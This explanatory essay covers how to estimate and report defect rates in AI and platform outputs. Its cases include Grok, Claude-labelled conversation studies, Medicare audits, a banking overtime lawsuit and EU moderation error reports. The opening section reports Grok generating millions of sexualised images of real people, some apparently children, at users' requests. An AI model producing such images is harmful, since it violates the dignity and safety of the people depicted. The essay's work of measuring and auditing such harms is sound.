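In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated how many sexualised images resulted. The campaign group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, classified 12,995 (65%) of the sampled images as sexualised, which extrapolates to about 3 million of the images Grok posted.

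With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error from sampling is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in the total. The judge's mistakes could matter much more. The group reported an F1 score of 95% for its tool. F1 is an average of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and sensitivity. The true rate is the flagged rate multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, so F1 alone isn't enough to tell whether to adjust the flagged rate up or down. If sensitivity is perfect, an F1 of 95% means precision is 90.5% and the true total is about 2.7 million. If precision is perfect, sensitivity is 90.5% and the total is about 3.3 million. That range is ten times as wide as the one from sampling error, but the total is in the millions at either end, provided the F1 score holds for images like those in the sample.

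The group also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or 0.5% of the sample, and extrapolated to about 23,000. At that rate, AI labels alone would be nearly useless, because wrongly flagging 1% of the sample would add 200 images, twice the number found. People therefore checked that the person in each flagged image was clearly under 18. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover images that the AI missed, so the true number could be well above the sampling interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. Checking a sample of the unflagged images, known as an elusion sample, would have shown roughly how many the AI missed.

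A spokesperson told South West Londoner that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). However, the group's own account describes manual review only for the images of children.

For the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This is 24 points lower than the figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted men and children and whose definition included anyone in swimwear or underwear. Both samples were too large for chance to explain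 the gap, and the different definitions probably account for much of it.

The rate also changed quickly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal attire, but that the share had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. AI Forensics had confirmed its earlier figures by examining 100 images by hand. A sample of that size is enough to detect a badly broken classifier, but its margin of error is about 10 points.

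*Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (AFP, 2026) reports that Musk's company xAI answered a request for comment with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies." Neither X nor xAI responded to Conger and colleagues. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI subsidiary said it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" misused the tool.

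The 3 million figure is good evidence that Grok posted sexualised images on a huge scale during those 11 days, but it doesn't measure what the states are suing over. The researchers didn't analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell who had consented or which photographs were already sexualised. They also took steps to avoid viewing illegal images of children, and their sample didn't cover images that users made privately on Grok's app or website.

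### A quarter of a million conversations and no transcripts

Anyone could look at Grok's public posts, but most chatbot conversations are private. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot programme that let outsiders study such conversations without reading them. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, did the same for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Claude read every sampled conversation and answered the questions. The researchers received only tallies and descriptions of clusters of conversations with similar answers.

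The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of 250,000 randomly chosen conversations. The tally's sampling margin is at most 0.2 percentage points, but Claude's labelling errors could shift it by far more. If the tally was 55% and Claude recognised 95% of such conversations but wrongly included 30% of the others, the true figure would be 38%. If Claude recognised only 70% and wrongly included 5% of the others, the true figure would be 77%. The researchers can't choose between these corrections without human labels for a random sample of the same conversations.

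They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. It adds that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Staff removed all the results of one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected its wording had misled Claude.

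The open-ended clusters are especially unsuitable for estimating defect rates. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude, when asked to name a problem in every conversation, will find one, however small. The instructions for describing clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence". An earlier manual check found that clusters failed to clearly describe only about 3% of their conversations, but it covered questions about topics, not Claude's judgements of its own behaviour. Anthropic strongly recommends against using the clusters to measure precisely how often a behaviour occurs. It recommends questions with fixed categories instead, although those still need calibrating.

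Rare defects may not appear in the results. To protect privacy, the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or users, and Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially. A behaviour that occurs in 0.006% of conversations would show up in only about 15 of 250,000. If it is missing from the results, the researchers can't tell whether it never happened, fell below the minimum or ended up in a larger cluster. Anthropic also redacted or removed clusters covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study, sometimes because they described ways around its safeguards. The samples excluded conversations from business and API customers.

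METR's study shows how a partial calibration can help. Claude estimated how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which is encouraging. But if every estimate were twice the real time, the correlation would be perfect and the apparent time saved would still be much too large. METR also wants to compare Claude models. If Claude overestimates more for tasks done with the newer model, that difference will look like extra productivity.

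The pilot can reveal kinds of use that the researchers didn't expect, and very large differences in the tallies are likely to be real. To support claims about defect rates, Anthropic could ask a random sample of users for permission to have people review their conversations, then publish only the counts of agreements and disagreements between those reviewers and Claude. Labels for 400 conversations would be enough to correct a common category to within about 5 percentage points, but only if the users who consented were similar to those who refused.

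## Stating the result so that it survives challenge

Suppose a chatbot sent 155 million replies in October. An auditor draws 10,000 of them at random and reviewers find 7 defects, an estimated rate of 0.07%. The company wants to advertise a defect rate below 0.1%, while a regulator suspects that the rate is above a legal limit of 0.05%. The estimate is consistent with both claims but proves neither. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a sample of this size would contain 7 or fewer defects about 22% of the time. If it were exactly 0.05%, the sample would contain 7 or more about 24% of the time.

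### Which end of the interval to report

Someone who alleges harm should rely on the lower limit of the interval, and someone who asserts safety should rely on the upper limit, because each has to show that their claim holds even if the sample happened to favor them. With exact one-sided 95% limits, which are also the ends of a two-sided 90% interval, the regulator can say that at least 0.033% of October's replies were defective, and the company can say that at most 0.132% were. The regulator therefore hasn't shown that the rate is above 0.05%, and the company hasn't shown that it is below 0.1%, so whichever of them has the burden of proof loses.

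A larger sample could let both succeed. If reviewers read 100,000 replies and found 70 defects, the limits would be about 0.057% and 0.085%.

The party that commissions a sample usually decides how much to spend on it, and it would have little reason to pay for a large one if it could recover the full estimate from a tiny one. Basing recovery on the lower limit gives it a reason, but leaves some harm uncompensated on average. A claimant could argue that the estimate should be enough, since civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. The estimate is a fairer figure when both sides have agreed on a large sample.

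### How Medicare recovers overpayments

Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, applies the first convention to money. Its contractors draw a random sample of the claims a doctor or clinic has submitted, work out how much Medicare overpaid on each, and extrapolate to all the claims in the frame. Auditors from the health department's inspector general normally recommend recovering the lower limit of a two-sided 90% interval, which should be below the true overpayment 95% of the time. The manual for Medicare's contractors generally calls for the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval, which is slightly less cautious. In either case the demand is:

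$$\text{demand} = N\left(\bar y - z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

*N* is the number of claims in the frame and *n* is the number sampled. The overpayments in the sample have average *ȳ* and standard deviation *s*. The multiplier *z* is 1.645 for the inspector general's limit and 1.282 for the contractors'.

Suppose a contractor samples 100 of a clinic's 20,000 claims and finds an average overpayment of $30, with a standard deviation of $80. The estimated total overpayment is $600,000, but the demand would be about $337,000 by the inspector general's method and $395,000 by the contractors'. With the same average from 400 claims, the inspector general's figure would rise to about $468,000. The clinic has little basis for objecting that a small sample is imprecise, because the imprecision reduces the amount demanded.

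Medicare contractors may extrapolate only if a provider's errors are sustained or frequent, or if documented efforts to educate the provider have failed. *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, implemented the law that sets this limit. CMS rewrote its sampling rules in 2018 and 2019 and updated them again in January 2023. Under the 2018 changes, AAPC reported, a contractor needs CMS's approval before sending its findings if the estimated overpayment exceeds $500,000 or a quarter of the provider's Medicare revenue over the previous 12 months.

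Providers challenge both the sample and the verdicts on individual claims. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), noted that the new rules gave providers more opportunity to test a contractor's method. A provider's statistician will typically try to recreate the frame, the draw and the calculation from the contractor's records, and will object to any part they can't reproduce. ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual* describes such experts as "almost uniformly horrified by the lack of scientific discipline" in the audits, although providers bring in these experts to help fight the audits.

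Challenging individual claims can be just as effective. In the example, each sampled claim has a weight of 200, so if the clinic shows that Medicare was right to pay one disputed claim of $300, the estimated total falls by $60,000.

### Twenty-one bankers

The lower limit allows only for sampling error, so it doesn't correct for a badly drawn sample. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), the California Supreme Court considered a claim for unpaid overtime by 260 bankers. The bank said they were exempt from overtime rules as outside salespeople, who spend more than half their working time selling away from the employer's premises. The trial judge heard from 21 of them, decided the bank had misclassified all 260, and awarded about $15 million including interest.

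The sample gave an average of 11.86 hours of overtime a week, with a margin of error of 5.14 hours, or 43.3%, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 6.72 to 17 hours. The Supreme Court called this margin intolerably large and found that the sample was too small and not random.

The judge in *Duran* chose a sample size of 20 without consulting either side's statistician or running a pilot study. The Supreme Court said he had picked a convenient number and added, "The same could be said of a sample of one." In an earlier California overtime case, *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, the two sides' experts planned the sample using a pilot of 50 employees. They questioned 295 people and reduced the margin of error to less than an hour a week. Given the variation in *Duran*, a 10% margin would have required testimony from roughly 150 of the 260 bankers.

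The sample was drawn at random, but later changes to it were not random. The judge dropped one banker because his work seemed atypical, and another failed to appear. After the draw, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the case. Four of the 20 people in the sample left, compared with fewer than one in 50 of the others. Two of the bankers whose testimony had helped the bank said the claimants' lawyers had strongly encouraged them to leave. The judge then added the two named plaintiffs, whom those lawyers had chosen. Earlier named plaintiffs had left the role after, or shortly before, testifying that they spent most of their time outside the office.

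If the judge had used the lower limit of 6.72 hours, the award before interest would have fallen from about $9 million to $5.1 million. That would have answered the objection about precision, but not the objection that the sample favoured the claimants.

The finding that the bank had misclassified everyone was also too strong. Even if the 19 randomly drawn bankers who testified had been a proper random sample, and the bank had misclassified all of them, up to 14% of the class, or 36 people, could still have been exempt. The judge had refused to hear the bank's evidence about anyone outside the sample. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, but left open whether a better sample could prove an employer's liability.

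### Fixing the plan before the review

Several of the faults in *Duran* came from changing the sample after the draw. An auditor can avoid such faults by writing down the claim to be tested, the sampling frame, the sample size, the defect standard, the formula and the treatment of missing records before anyone reads an output. Both sides can keep a copy of this plan, or the auditor can publish its cryptographic fingerprint, as with the list of records.

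A small change made after seeing the results can reverse a conclusion. The chatbot company needed four defects or fewer in 10,000 replies to show a rate below 0.1%, and its reviewers found seven. Suppose its managers look again at the seven and decide that three are too minor to count. With four defects, the upper limit falls from 0.132% to 0.092%, and the company can make its claim. The managers may sincerely believe the three replies were harmless, but they probably wouldn't have looked so closely at the standard if the company had passed the audit. They also look again only at the defects, not at the 9,993 replies that reviewers had cleared.

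If the standard has to change during the review, the auditor should report the results under both the old standard and the new one, so readers can decide how much the change matters.

Searching many categories can also produce a misleading result. Suppose a regulator divides a sample of 10,000 outputs equally among 50 topics, and the true defect rate is 1% in every topic. Each topic has 200 outputs and should contain about two defects. The chance that a given topic contains six or more is 1.6%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 55%. A regulator who reported only that topic could announce a defect rate of 3% for answers about tax, for example, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%. The interval excludes the true rate because the regulator picked the topic for its high count.

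The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of categories searched. If the overall limit is 5% and there are 50 topics, the limit for each topic is 0.1%. A topic would then need at least nine defects before the regulator could say that its rate was above 1%, which makes real differences harder to detect. Alternatively, the regulator can treat the first search's result for tax as a suspicion and test it on a fresh sample of tax answers. The ordinary interval is valid for the new sample, provided the regulator doesn't combine the two samples.

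The same problem arises if a company searches for its best topic and advertises that one. A report should therefore state how many categories the auditor examined, including those with unremarkable results.

### What the report should contain

A reader with access to the records should be able to repeat the audit from the report alone. For the invented audit, the main entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
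|---|---|
| Claim to be tested | Fewer than 0.1% of October's replies were defective |
| Population | All 155 million replies sent to consumers from October 1 to 31 |
| Frame and exclusions | Live log of every consumer reply, including those users later deleted; excludes business accounts |
| Seed | 20 digits from public dice rolls, with the method for turning them into a selection |
| Sample size and reason | 10,000, giving an 82% chance of proving the claim if the true rate is 0.03% |
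| Defect standard | The full text, dated before the review |
| Reviewer error | Reviewers caught all 200 seeded defects; a second person confirmed all 7 flags |
| Weights | Equal; each sampled reply stands for 15,500 |
| Interval | Exact one-sided 95% limits of 0.033% and 0.132% |
| Missing records | None of the 10,000 |
| Decisions made after seeing data | None |

Some of these entries matter more to one side than the other. If reviewers had caught only 80% of the seeded defects, the company would have to raise its upper limit to about 0.164%, but the regulator's lower limit would still be valid, because missed defects mean the true rate is higher than the measured one. False alarms mean the true rate is lower than measured, so they undermine the regulator's lower limit but not the company's upper limit. The regulator therefore most needs someone to check the flagged replies, while the company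 needs evidence about the ones reviewers cleared.

Missing records would matter even more at such a low rate. Counting ten of them as defective would raise the company's upper limit to about 0.25%.

### Seven defects, stated three ways

The regulator could write:

> At least 0.033% of the replies this service sent to consumers in October failed the written standard, at 95% confidence. That is more than 1,600 defective replies a day on average.

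The company could write:

> At most 0.132% of the replies this service sent to consumers in October failed the written standard, at 95% confidence. That is no more than about 6,600 defective replies a day on average.

Both statements should also give the count of 7 in 10,000, so that readers can calculate the estimate of 3,500 a day. The company has not proved its original claim of less than 0.1%, and its report should say so.

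Readers should reject a third version:

> Independent testing proves that our service is 99.93% safe.

This presents an estimate as a certainty and turns a result for October into a promise about the future. It also implies that any reply that met the standard is safe, although the standard may not cover every kind of harm. People may also take it to mean that 99.93% of users will be fine, but if defects are independent, someone who receives 1,000 replies has about an even chance of getting at least one that is defective.

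Critics can overstate the result too. If they write in a headline that the service "may be giving 6,600 bad replies a day", they are using the company's upper limit as if it were evidence of harm, although the sample is equally compatible with about 1,600.

How serious 3,500 defective replies a day are depends on the kind of defect. Spelling mistakes would be a nuisance. But if the defects were dangerous medical advice and one in 1,000 led to a serious injury, the service would injure three or four people a day, or nearly 1,300 a year, even though fewer than one reply in a million would cause an injury. A company that reports only the rate hides this, so a report about a large service should always give the expected number of cases as well.

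### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of automated moderation software, which removes or restricts content. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a standard template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity). Companies must explain the indicators, but the template has no field for a sample size or a confidence interval.

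The first reports from large platforms in this format covered July to December 2025 and came out in early 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
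| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave up content that broke no rules. It is nearly useless when violations are rare. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, although by its own figures its software missed almost half of the violations. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of that set broke the rules, and software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

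TikTok's figures for precision (97.6%), recall (93.8%) and accuracy (91.8%) suggest a different problem. If the three belong together, TikTok calculated them on a set with almost no sound posts that had stayed up, whereas on a real platform sound posts should vastly outnumber violations. At that precision and recall, for every 1,000 items the software correctly removed, it wrongly removed about 25 and missed about 66. If the set contained nothing else, the accuracy would be 1,000 out of 1,091, or 91.7%. The reported 91.8% leaves room for only about 15 sound items that the software correctly left alone.

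A likely explanation is that TikTok counted only the violations it had found. Social Media Today reported, from TikTok's figures, that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same percentage as the recall. TikTok's recall therefore seems to be the share of known violations that software handled, with those left to human moderators counted as misses. It would leave out violations that neither software nor people noticed. To estimate those, TikTok would have to review an elusion sample of the posts still online.

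The template may encourage this approach, because its instructions call for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". A company can measure precision by checking a sample of removals, but it can't measure recall without looking at what the software left up.

Without a sample size, readers can't tell how close even a well-measured figure is likely to be to the true rate. X's precision of 99.8% could come from one mistake in 500 checked removals, in which case the true share of mistakes could be as high as 1.1%. It could also come from 1,000 mistakes in 500,000, which would put the true share very close to 0.2%.

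A small error rate also produces many errors at this scale. Social Media Today put TikTok's removals in the same six months at about 112 million. If software made 93.8% of them and was wrong 2.4% of the time, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, or nearly 14,000 a day.

Successful appeals can show that a system makes many mistakes, but they don't give its overall error rate, because users are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect. Those roughly 50 million reversals are evidence of a very large number of mistakes, and they don't include mistakes that nobody appealed.

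Even the count of decisions can be uncertain. Platforms also have to submit a record of each restriction to a public database, which should roughly match their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn reported about 4 million restrictions made on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, while the database contained only about 150,000. An auditor would have to explain that gap before using either number as a denominator.

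AI companies have begun to publish reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the Act's categories don't suit chatbots well. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and refers readers to the standard templates for data. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot and says the format is "not always suitable" for such a service. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 says the company tracks precision, recall and error rates for the filters on its AI search features, but gives no figures. Microsoft argues that these features don't generally carry out "content moderation" as the Act defines it, because users don't provide the outputs.

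That reading is somewhat persuasive, since the Act's error rates were designed for decisions about what users post. The question will matter more from January 2027, when ChatGPT has to comply with the stricter rules for very large search engines. The Commission designated it as one on August 31, 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI could then report that its filters are right 99% of the time without disclosing how often the replies they let through are harmful or wrong.
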